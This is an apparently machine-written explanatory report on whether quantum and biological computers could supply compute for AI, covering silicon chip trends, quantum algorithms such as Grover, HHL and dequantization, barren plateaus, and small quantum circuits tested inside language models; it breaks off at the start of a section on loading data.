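# Quantum and biological computing as future sources of computing power for AI

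## What AI computation requires, and what quantum and biological computers are

Today's AI runs on silicon chips. Quantum computers store and process information in very small physical systems, such as single ions, that follow the laws of quantum mechanics. Biological computers calculate with living cells or molecules such as DNA. Working devices of both kinds exist, and some researchers and companies hope they will one day supplement or even replace the chips AI now uses. How plausible this is depends on what calculations AI requires, how cheaply silicon chips already perform them, and what the newer machines are good at.

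### Training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The network turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of parameters called matrices. Every parameter in these matrices is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. These are floating-point operations (FLOP), so the network performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Compute is the amount of such calculation that an AI system uses or has available.

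Running a trained model to get an output is inference, and 2 FLOP per parameter per token is roughly its price. Training, the adjustment of the parameters on data until the model performs well, costs three times as much per token. The network first makes its prediction (2 FLOP per parameter). The training program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes two matrix multiplications for every one on the way forward: one gives the correction to the layer's own parameters, the other carries the error back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP, and the standard estimate of training cost follows:

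C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of the network for any one token, so N includes only the parameters used for that token.

LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because Meta published the details. The largest version has 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run took about 1.032 million chip-hours, or 21 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to show the scale of the task. Dividing the total FLOP by the chip time gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (FLOP/s) for each chip, a little under half of the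 A100's peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴. That is respectable, because chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data.

The largest runs are now about a thousand times bigger. The largest known is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware and models. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures, so the true record is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use a few times 10²⁷ FLOP. The growth is uneven, however, and OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training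 a model receives after its initial training on a large body of text.

A FLOP count leaves out the work of moving data. The chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can multiply them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy of fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for one floating-point operation on the processor. Those figures are for older, 45-nanometre-class chips, so the exact ratio should not be applied to new ones, but fetching data from a separate chip still takes more energy than computing with it. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) also identifies off-chip memory access as the main source of both energy use and delay, in training as well as inference.

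Inference shows the effect most clearly. Suppose a single current chip, NVIDIA's Rubin, runs the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA for one user. At 16 bits per parameter, the model fills 130 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to produce each token. Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes a second, so this takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, would take 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces many tokens, but Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth rather than compute still often limits inference. A new kind of computer that speeds up the arithmetic but not the memory reads would do little for such work.

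### The chips of 2026 and the limits of silicon

NVIDIA's Rubin chip is a fair example of the hardware that quantum and biological computers would compete with. It runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and move less data to and from memory. The table gives NVIDIA's published peak rates. The last column divides them by 1,800 watts, the power per chip that NVIDIA assumed for one configuration in a June 2026 datasheet.

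| Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10¹² |
| 4-bit (training) | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 19 × 10¹² |

According to NVIDIA, a data centre with a 100-megawatt supply holds 40,000 of these chips, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling, networking and everything else. If the chips sustained 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 90 days.

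Morgan Stanley estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that NVIDIA charges large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin chip and that a complete rack of 72 chips costs them about $7.8 million. That is about $108,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack's hardware. Over four years, again at 40% of the 16-bit peak, each chip would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of hardware. A rival technology would have to beat that figure, which improves every year.

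Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. The measure multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. It has grown more slowly over the longer term, doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

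Performance per watt has improved at a similar rate, doubling every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Rubin only partly fits this trend. Its power rose along with its speed, from about 1 kilowatt for a Blackwell chip to between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds no clear gain in FLOP per joule for a single chip. That looks right at 16 bits. For 4-bit training, however, NVIDIA claims four times Blackwell's speed, which would be a real improvement for about twice the power. A similar gain may not come again, because number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can't get much smaller.

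*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all chips today. The paper calculates an upper bound from the energy lost in the wires that connect a chip's parts, separately adds up the main energy uses of a processor designed only for efficiency, and combines the results into a single estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That was about two hundred times the efficiency of processors at the time, and Rubin's 1.9 × 10¹³ suggests that most of the room for improvement remains, though the estimate is intended to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a two-hundredfold gain would take about sixteen years.

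Thermodynamics sets a much higher limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, so at room temperature one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. One FLOP involves many bits, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the ceiling Ho and colleagues calculated, but the gap is wide enough to show that their ceiling applies to a particular technology and that physics allows a more efficient one.

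A quantum or biological machine that looks competitive on paper with the chips of 2026, but takes ten years to build, will therefore have to compete with the chips of 2036. If present trends held until then, silicon would offer about 54 times as much performance per dollar as it does now, and 29 times as much per watt, though the trends may well not hold.

### Quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in quantum bits, or qubits, each of which can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination of both called a superposition. Two numbers called amplitudes, α and β, describe the combination. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. After the measurement, the qubit is in whichever state was measured, and the original values of α and β are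 lost.

A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of bits that a measurement could return. The amplitudes determine how likely each string is, but they cannot be read directly. Thirty-six qubits have about 69 billion amplitudes, more than the large LLaMA model has parameters, which is why the idea of holding a neural network in a few dozen qubits attracts people, but measuring 36 qubits returns only 36 bits.

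A program for a quantum computer is a sequence of gates followed by a measurement. Each gate acts on one or a few qubits and changes the amplitudes in a fixed, reversible way. The machine's power comes from the fact that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative or complex. The Hadamard gate, one of the most common, turns a qubit in state 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a qubit in state 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. After one Hadamard gate, a qubit that started in state 0 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured, like a tossed coin. After a second Hadamard gate, with no measurement in between, there are two routes to each outcome. The routes to 1 have amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, and the routes to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1. The qubit therefore gives 0 with certainty, whereas a coin tossed a second time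 is as random as before. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference.

A quantum program can put twenty qubits into an equal superposition of all 1,048,576 possible strings and apply a calculation to the whole superposition in one pass. If the user measures the qubits at that point, the result is one random string and the answer for it, which a laptop with a random-number generator could also produce. A quantum computer therefore does not try every answer at once and read off the best, as popular accounts often claim. To get anything useful, the programmer must find a series of gates that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers grow, without knowing beforehand which answers are right.

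For some problems such a series of gates exists. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found one for searching a list that has no helpful order. Each round of gates shifts a little more amplitude towards the item wanted, and for a list of N items the best time to measure is after about 0.8 × √N rounds. A list of 1,048,576 items takes about 800 rounds, while an ordinary computer would need about half a million checks on average. This is called a quadratic speedup, because a task of N steps is reduced to about √N steps. Mathematicians have proved that no greater speedup is possible for this kind of search. A few problems have more structure that interference can exploit, which allows an exponential speedup, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, or a power of that logarithm. Simulating molecules, which are themselves quantum systems, is the leading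 candidate. Researchers are still investigating and debating whether training neural networks also allows an exponential speedup.

All of this assumes reliable qubits. A physical qubit is one piece of hardware, such as an ion held in place by electric fields or a small superconducting circuit, and errors are frequent. A gate on two qubits fails between once in a hundred and once in ten thousand times, depending on the machine, while useful algorithms may need billions of gates. Engineers therefore encode one reliable logical qubit across several physical qubits, often hundreds, and use error correction, which repeatedly detects and undoes errors while the calculation runs. A machine whose error correction lets it run long calculations reliably is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer. When a company announces a number of qubits, it matters a great deal whether they are physical or logical.

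### Biological computers

Biological computing covers two separate lines of work. One is the neuron-based computer, in which researchers grow living nerve cells, usually from stem cells, on or around a grid of tiny electrodes called a microelectrode array. The cells may form a flat layer or an organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue that here resembles part of a brain. An ordinary computer turns the input into electrical pulses, and the array delivers them to the cells and records how the cells fire in response. Neurons change their connections with experience, so researchers can try to train the tissue itself by following some responses with one kind of stimulation and other responses with another. Alternatively, they can leave the tissue as it is and train only a simple classifier on its responses, a method called reservoir computing. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second,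 which is extremely slow compared with a chip. They are attractive for computing because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and stores its memories in the same connections that do the processing, so it doesn't have to fetch them from a separate memory.

Molecular computing uses reactions between molecules such as DNA, either outside cells or in cells that serve only as containers. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T, and two strands bind where their bases match, A with T and C with G. A designer can choose sequences so that an input strand attaches to a prepared complex of strands and pushes another strand off it. The freed strand then serves as the input of the next reaction, and a series of such reactions can carry out logical operations or add up weighted signals as a small neural network does. A reaction may take minutes or hours, but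 a test tube holds trillions of strands that react at the same time. DNA also stores data far more densely than any chip.

Quantum and biological computers don't operate on floating-point numbers, so FLOP/s is not a meaningful measure of their performance. Comparing them with silicon chips requires measuring the time, energy and money each needs to produce an equally good result on the same task.

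### Three ways to contribute to AI

Quantum and biological computers might help AI in different ways, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. The most ambitious is to do the same calculation faster, for instance to produce the trained weights of a language model in less time than a data centre full of Rubin GPUs. The time must be measured from when the data leave ordinary storage to when the result is back in it, because an AI company needs its trained model as ordinary numbers that it can copy and run.

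A slower machine could still be worth having if it did the same work with less energy or memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 950 in 2030. But electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. A Rubin chip and its share of the building use about 88,000 kilowatt-hours over four years, which costs $7,000 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $108,000 for the hardware. A computer that used no electricity but cost a tenth more to build would therefore cost more overall. It would still be worth buying where the grid cannot supply another 100 megawatts at any price, a limit that data centre builders increasingly face.

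OECD's *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* describes how tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics, can compress language models, cutting memory and computation by a factor of 10 to 100 in some research. Vendors sell this technique as "quantum-inspired", but it runs entirely on ordinary chips, so it strengthens the case for silicon over quantum computers.

Finally, a new machine might supply something that silicon cannot provide at any reasonable cost. A quantum computer might calculate the properties of molecules accurately enough to give an AI model training data that no ordinary computer could produce. The OECD article also mentions quantum sensors, which detect very faint magnetic or chemical signals and would give AI systems new measurements to learn from, though a sensor is not a source of compute. Living neurons might turn out to learn from fewer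 examples than artificial networks need, and DNA circuits can work inside a cell, where no chip fits. The price of a FLOP hardly matters for contributions like these. Their value depends on whether the data or the ability makes AI systems better, and on whether someone finds a way to get the same thing from silicon first.

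## Quantum algorithms for training and running neural networks

A quantum computer can do AI's existing work faster only with an algorithm that reaches the same result in far fewer steps. Some proposed algorithms would search for an answer or solve equations for an ordinary neural network, then return its weights to a conventional computer. Others would replace all or part of the network with a trainable quantum circuit.

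### Grover's search

Grover's search works for any problem in which a program can check a proposed answer, so in theory it fits AI easily. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) uses the example of a phone directory whose names are in random order. Suppose it has 1,048,576 names. The computer starts with all of them in equal superposition, each with amplitude 1/1024, and then repeats two steps. The first flips the sign of the right name's amplitude to −1/1024, which changes no probability. The second reflects every amplitude about the average. That average is almost exactly 1/1024, so the wrong names' amplitudes hardly change, but the right name's amplitude goes from 2/1024 below the average to 2/1024 above it, at 3/1024. The next round raises it to about 5/1024. By round 804 it is close to 1, and further rounds would shrink it again, so the user has to know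 when to stop.

Training could in principle be a search of this kind, with every possible setting of the weights as an item on the list. A toy network with 50 one-bit weights has about 10¹⁵ settings, and if only one passes a given test, Grover's method finds it in roughly 26 million rounds. But the weights of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fill about 10¹² bits, so the number of rounds would have more than 150 billion digits. Ordinary training doesn't need this search because it uses the slope of the error to determine which way to adjust each weight. Grover's method doesn't use slopes.

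Quantum search is better suited to choices that have no gradient to follow, such as which of many network designs to train. But checking each design requires a complete training run, which the quantum computer would have to perform in superposition. A quadratic speedup of the search is of little use unless the machine can also train networks at a reasonable speed.

### Solving linear equations

Most proposals for faster training and inference rely on matrix arithmetic, and many go back to HHL, an algorithm for linear equations from *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). The equations have the form Ax = b, where A is a known N × N matrix, b is a known list of N numbers, and x is the list to find.

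HHL uses the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue, λ. Any list b is a mixture of eigenvectors, and solving the equations means dividing each part of the mixture by its own eigenvalue. If b consists of equal parts of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 1/4, then x contains four times as much of the second as of the first. The algorithm does this in four steps:

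1. It encodes b in the amplitudes of a quantum state. Thirty qubits are enough for a billion entries, although preparing the state can itself take a long time.
2. It lets the state evolve under rules that A determines, for a superposition of different times. This procedure, phase estimation, separates b into its eigenvector parts and writes each part's eigenvalue into a second group of qubits.
3. It rotates one extra qubit by an angle that depends on the eigenvalue, so that the qubit's amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1/λ.
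4. It runs phase estimation backwards to erase the eigenvalues, and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold a state whose amplitudes are proportional to x. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed.

The running time depends largely on the matrix's sparsity s (the number of non-zero entries in each row) and its condition number κ (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest). When κ is large, the last step usually fails. Its chance of success can be as low as about 1/κ², although a generalisation of Grover's method reduces the number of repetitions to about κ. For an error of ε in the output state, the whole algorithm takes about log(N) × s² × κ² / ε steps. The conjugate gradient method, a standard algorithm for classical (ordinary) computers, takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps on matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive.

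For a system of a billion equations with ten non-zero entries per row, an error of 1% and a condition number κ of 100, the formulas give about 3 × 10⁹ steps for HHL and 5 × 10¹¹ for the classical method, ignoring constants. If κ is 10,000, HHL needs more steps than the classical method, about 3 × 10¹³ compared with 5 × 10¹². The exponential speedup exists only for matrices whose condition number stays small as they grow.

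Better algorithm design cannot remove the dependence on the condition number κ. Harrow and colleagues showed how to write any quantum calculation as a linear system whose condition number grows with the number of gates. If a solver's running time grew only with the logarithm of κ, quantum computers could solve a very large class of problems that almost nobody believes they can solve. The same construction is evidence that the speedup is real, because a classical program that matched HHL on all such systems could simulate any quantum computer efficiently. The dependence on precision was easier to improve. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) replaced phase estimation with another technique and obtained a running time that grows with a power of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

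HHL outputs x as a quantum state, and reading out all N entries requires at least N runs, which cancels the speedup. The algorithm is useful when the user wants only a summary of x, such as the total weight of some of its entries, but a company that trains a model wants every parameter.

### Training as one large linear system

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, proposed a way to train an ordinary neural network with an HHL-type solver. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the slope of the error for each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill. The slopes depend nonlinearly on the weights, but the solver accepts only linear equations, so the proposal rewrites the problem in three stages.

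The first stage approximates the update by a polynomial in the weights. The second, Carleman linearization, treats every power and product of the weights as a separate variable. Suppose a network has a single weight u and each update replaces u with 0.9u + 0.1u². If v stands for u², the update becomes 0.9u + 0.1v, which is linear. Squaring the update rule gives the update for v, which is 0.81v plus terms in u³ and u⁴. Each new variable's update introduces still higher powers, so the method drops everything above a chosen power. Starting from u = 0.5 and dropping everything above u², two updates give 0.4478, while the exact answer is 0.4501.

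For a real network with 65 billion weights, the list of variables includes about 4 × 10²¹ pairwise products. That is far too many for any ordinary memory, but 72 qubits have enough amplitudes for all of them.

The third stage joins the T + 1 successive lists of variables from T training updates into one very long list. In each block of equations, the list at one step minus the updated list from the step before equals a known constant. Solving this one system yields the entire history of the training run, and measuring the part for the last step gives the trained weights.

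For a network with n weights trained over T updates, Liu and colleagues derive a running time of T times a polynomial in log n and 1/ε under the most favourable conditions, and T² times such a polynomial under somewhat weaker ones. Ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to n × T. The large LLaMA needed about 350,000 updates, the square of which is 1.2 × 10¹¹, while its training took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The remaining factors in the quantum running time could be very large, but the gap of twelve orders of magnitude explains the interest in these algorithms.

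However, the network must be sparse, meaning that most weights are zero and the update of each weight depends on only a few others. This keeps the matrix sparse enough for the solver and allows the weights to be loaded and read out quickly. To achieve this, Liu and colleagues prune a trained network, deleting the smallest 90% of its weights. But Wolf and colleagues point out that the readout is efficient only if the number of non-zero weights does not grow with the model. The 10% left after pruning still grows in proportion to the network, and for LLaMA it would be 6.5 billion weights.

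The training must also be dissipative, meaning that small errors shrink from one update to the next. They do in the example above, because the factors 0.9 and 0.81 are both below 1. In a neural network, this corresponds to an error surface that curves upwards in nearly all directions around the current weights. In directions where it curves downwards, the error from the dropped terms grows exponentially.

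Liu and colleagues tested this condition on ordinary computers, using an image-recognition network with 7 million weights. They trained it conventionally, kept the largest 10% of the weights, then trained it further while measuring the curvature. Their estimate of the linearization error fell at first and then rose exponentially. To contain it, they propose reading the weights out every 100 updates and loading them back in, which resets the error but reduces the network's accuracy each time. They also examined a network with 103 million weights, but only immediately after pruning, because measuring the curvature took so much computation. Upward curvature dominated there too, which is encouraging for the first few updates but does not show how the error would behave later.

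Even if the proposal worked, the quantum computer would take over only after conventional training had produced a network to prune. The proposal also assumes that someone can write down the polynomial's coefficients, which depend on the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for complicated networks this work might grow with the network's size. Wolf and colleagues estimated the resources needed for the whole procedure and found that it would gain an advantage over ordinary training only for models with more than 10²⁰ parameters.

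### Inference and the cost of depth

Nonlinear functions make it difficult to run a trained network on a quantum computer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which suits a quantum computer, and then applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, which is harder because quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes. Earlier proposals involved measuring the state after each layer, applying the function on an ordinary computer and loading the result back into the quantum computer, which lost much of the speedup.

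*Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the calculation in quantum form through all the layers. The networks resemble ResNet, a common design for image recognition in which each layer adds its result to its own input. The method needs this addition because without it the amplitudes that carry the signal could become arbitrarily small, and recovering them could take around Nᵏ steps for an input of N numbers and a network of k layers. The output is a sample from the network's probabilities, accurate to within an error ε, which is enough to classify an image and, in principle, to choose the next token of a text.

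The speedup depends on which data the quantum computer can read through QRAM (quantum random access memory), proposed hardware that would let it read many stored items in superposition. The first two rows of the table leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Data in QRAM | Quantum steps | Exact classical steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | N² | Quadratic |
| Weights | N | N⁴ | Quartic |
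| Weights and input | polylog(N/ε)ᵏ | N² | Exponential while k is small and fixed |

Polylog means some power of the logarithm. The first two speedups come largely from the choice of network. The network multiplies every number in one processed copy of the input by every number in another, which gives N² products. Two groups of qubits placed side by side hold all these products automatically, while an ordinary computer has to calculate them. A third copy would increase the speedup further, but nothing suggests it would make the network more accurate. The comparison also allows the quantum computer a small error while requiring the classical calculation to be exact. A classical method allowed the same error might be much faster than an exact one.

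The exponential speedup in the last row applies to a more ordinary network, but it shrinks as layers are added. A linear operation can square a list of numbers only if the operation contains those numbers. For example, multiplying x by a matrix with x's entries on the diagonal squares each entry. To apply a nonlinear function, each layer's circuit must therefore include several copies of the circuit that produced its input. Those copies contain copies of the layer before, so the number of operations multiplies with every layer.

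For an input of one million numbers, log N is about 20 in base 2. If we ignore constants and take the lowest power, k layers take about 20ᵏ steps, which is 400 for two layers, 3.2 million for five, and 10¹³ for ten. An ordinary chip needs about 10¹² multiplications for the ten-layer network, nearly all of them in its large final layer, so the quantum algorithm has no advantage at that depth. The paper's full bound grows faster because it raises the logarithm of √N/ε to the power 2k + 1. For an error of 0.001, that logarithm is also about 20, and five layers take 2 × 10¹⁴ steps.

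Rattew and colleagues suspect that no quantum algorithm can avoid this growth in general, and they recommend the method for wide, shallow networks. They suggest that combining techniques might make about 25 layers possible, with a loss of precision. Language models have dozens of layers, and each layer uses the output of the previous one.

### Dequantization

An exponential speedup over the best known classical algorithm can disappear when someone finds a better classical algorithm. This happened in 2018 to Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash's quantum method for recommending products, which had been one of the strongest candidates for such a speedup in machine learning.

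The problem starts with a large, mostly unknown table that has a row for each user and a column for each product. People's tastes tend to fall into a few types, so a table built from only k patterns (a table of rank k) approximates the full one well. The quantum algorithm produced a good recommendation in time that grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, while all known classical methods took time proportional to the number of users and products. It seemed obvious that a classical computer would at least have to read the data.

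Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, set out to prove that no classical algorithm could keep up with the quantum algorithm, but found one that did. To prepare quantum states quickly, Kerenidis and Prakash stored the table in a structure that keeps running totals of the squares of its entries. Tang noticed that an ordinary computer can use the same structure to pick entries at random with probability proportional to their squares. It would pick the 3 from a row containing 3 and 4, for example, with probability 9/25. Large entries affect the result most, so a modest number of these picks is enough to build a small table with nearly the same patterns as the large one and to draw a recommendation from it.

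Researchers call this dequantization. Tang concluded that, in general, a quantum algorithm that assumes its data arrive as ready-made quantum states should be compared with a classical algorithm that can sample from the same data. *Quantum-inspired classical algorithms for principal component analysis and supervised clustering* (2018) then used the same tools to remove the exponential quantum speedups for two other machine-learning methods.

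A dequantized algorithm may still be slower in practice than the quantum one. The running time of Tang's algorithm contains the twelfth power of the rank and the twelfth power of 1/ε, where ε is the error. For rank 10 and an error of 10%, those two factors multiply to 10²⁴. Tang expected better analysis to lower the exponents. The result disproved the exponential speedup, but a large polynomial one could remain.

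Tang's technique doesn't work on every problem, because it relies on the data having low rank. *An Exponential Separation Between Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Linear Systems* (2024) proves that for some linear systems, algorithms of this type are exponentially slower than quantum solvers. Liu and colleagues argue that their training method is hard to dequantize, because a classical program that could solve every dissipative nonlinear equation of the relevant kind could also simulate any quantum computer. That argument applies to the hardest equations of this kind. Those that arise in training a real network may be easier, and no one has shown otherwise.

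### Trainable quantum circuits

The methods above need large fault-tolerant machines. Researchers developed trainable quantum circuits partly because small ones can run on existing hardware. Each circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, many of which rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle that acts as a weight. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times and averages the measurements to estimate the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one. An ordinary computer then adjusts the angles, and the cycle repeats.

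In ordinary training, a single backward pass gives the slope for every parameter. The standard method on quantum hardware finds the slopes one angle at a time, with two extra sets of runs for each, so a circuit with a million angles would need two million sets of runs for a single update.

A more serious problem is the barren plateau, which Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024) describe as a key obstacle to the approach in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*. In many circuits, as the number of qubits grows, nearly every setting of the angles gives almost the same loss, so the slopes shrink toward zero. If the variance of the slope halves with each added qubit, a typical slope at 50 qubits is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Distinguishing the slope for one angle from zero then takes around 10¹⁵ runs, or more than thirty years at a million runs per second.

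In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) trace barren plateaus to the size of the space in which the circuit works. The loss measures the overlap between the input state and the quantity being measured, after the circuit has acted. Both are vectors in a space whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and two vectors in such a space are nearly always almost perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. Designers can avoid this by restricting the circuit, for instance by keeping it shallow or building in symmetries, so that the relevant part of the calculation stays in a much smaller space. But then an ordinary computer can often do the calculation too. Cerezo and colleagues examined the common ways of avoiding barren plateaus and found a classical simulation for each. Some of these simulations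 need a quantum computer at the beginning to collect data about the input state, but not during training.

Cerezo and colleagues present this as a pattern across many cases, not a theorem. They construct an artificial circuit that has no barren plateau and that nobody knows how to simulate. Well-chosen starting angles might also keep training in a useful region of a circuit that is flat almost everywhere else, and larger machines may show that some circuits work better than theory predicts. According to *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the field's central unresolved issue is that circuits expressive enough to be useful tend to be hard to train, while those that train well tend to be easy to simulate.

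Two experiments in 2026 put small quantum circuits inside language models. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026) reports that adding only 6,000 parameters improved perplexity by 1.4% on a 156-qubit IBM machine. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better. However, the circuits in the hardware runs acted on two qubits at a time, so each was equivalent to multiplying by a 4 × 4 matrix, which a phone can do.

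Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, went further and replaced whole blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters and 48 blocks. Their module takes the 2,048 numbers that one block passes to the next and splits them among 32 circuits of eight qubits each. It has about 145,000 trainable parameters, roughly 90% of them in an ordinary linear step after the measurements. One such module replaced eight consecutive blocks, or 16% of the model's parameters, and perplexity on a standard test rose by only 0.9%. Those blocks came from the middle of the model, where deleting any single one does little harm. The team trained the circuits entirely in simulation on ordinary computers, then ran them on an IBM quantum processor. The longest of these hardware tests covered two passages of 15 tokens.

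The team also tested several substitutes for the second block, one of the most important in the model. The original model had a perplexity of 8.67. Deleting the block raised it to 11.94, and the quantum module brought it back down to 9.31, recovering most of the loss. But an ordinary neural network of the same size reached 9.01. Circuits with the links between their qubits switched off, or with their angles frozen at random values, also did slightly better than the fully trained version. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage, and their results suggest that any benefit from the circuits does not depend on their being quantum.

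### The need for structure

Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers, is exponentially faster than any known classical method, while Grover's search is only quadratically faster. Researchers have long suspected that the difference lies in the input. Shor's algorithm finds the period of a sequence that is guaranteed to repeat, as only a tiny fraction of sequences do, while Grover's search assumes nothing about the list it searches. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) proves one version of this suspicion. An AI research system at the company Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

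Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input T times. By the theorem, a classical algorithm can estimate the probability that the quantum one answers yes, to within an error ε, on all but a fraction δ of possible inputs, with at most (4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸ reads. This bound is polynomial in T, so on most inputs a quantum computer cannot reduce the number of reads exponentially.

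The probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit that influences its value substantially. The classical algorithm reads that bit, fixes its value in the polynomial, and repeats with the most influential remaining bit until reading more would hardly change the answer. Turturean proved the conjecture. The best earlier general result allowed the bit's influence to shrink exponentially with the degree, which would have made the classical algorithm useless. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) has since given a shorter proof.

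The bound leaves room for speedups that are large but not exponential. For example, with T = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it allows the classical algorithm 7 × 10³⁴ reads. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, point out that the corresponding statement for search problems is false, because Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry have described a problem with a random input in which a quantum computer finds a valid answer with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one. The theorem counts only reads, so it does not limit how much faster a quantum computer might process the data after reading it.

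The theorem applies to most inputs, but almost every possible input is random noise. The text and images used to train AI models are full of regularities, so the theorem does not rule out an exponential speedup in learning from them. It does imply that, for yes-or-no questions, any exponential saving in reads must come from a special property of the data, as the saving in Shor's algorithm comes from periodicity. No one has yet found a property of text that a quantum algorithm can exploit in this way.

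## Moving data into and out of a quantum computer

The algorithms described so far mostly begin with the data already inside the quantum computer and end with the answer still in a quantum state. Most published step counts leave out the work of moving numbers between ordinary storage and the quantum computer. For a large model, this can be more work than the calculation itself.

### Loading a list of numbers

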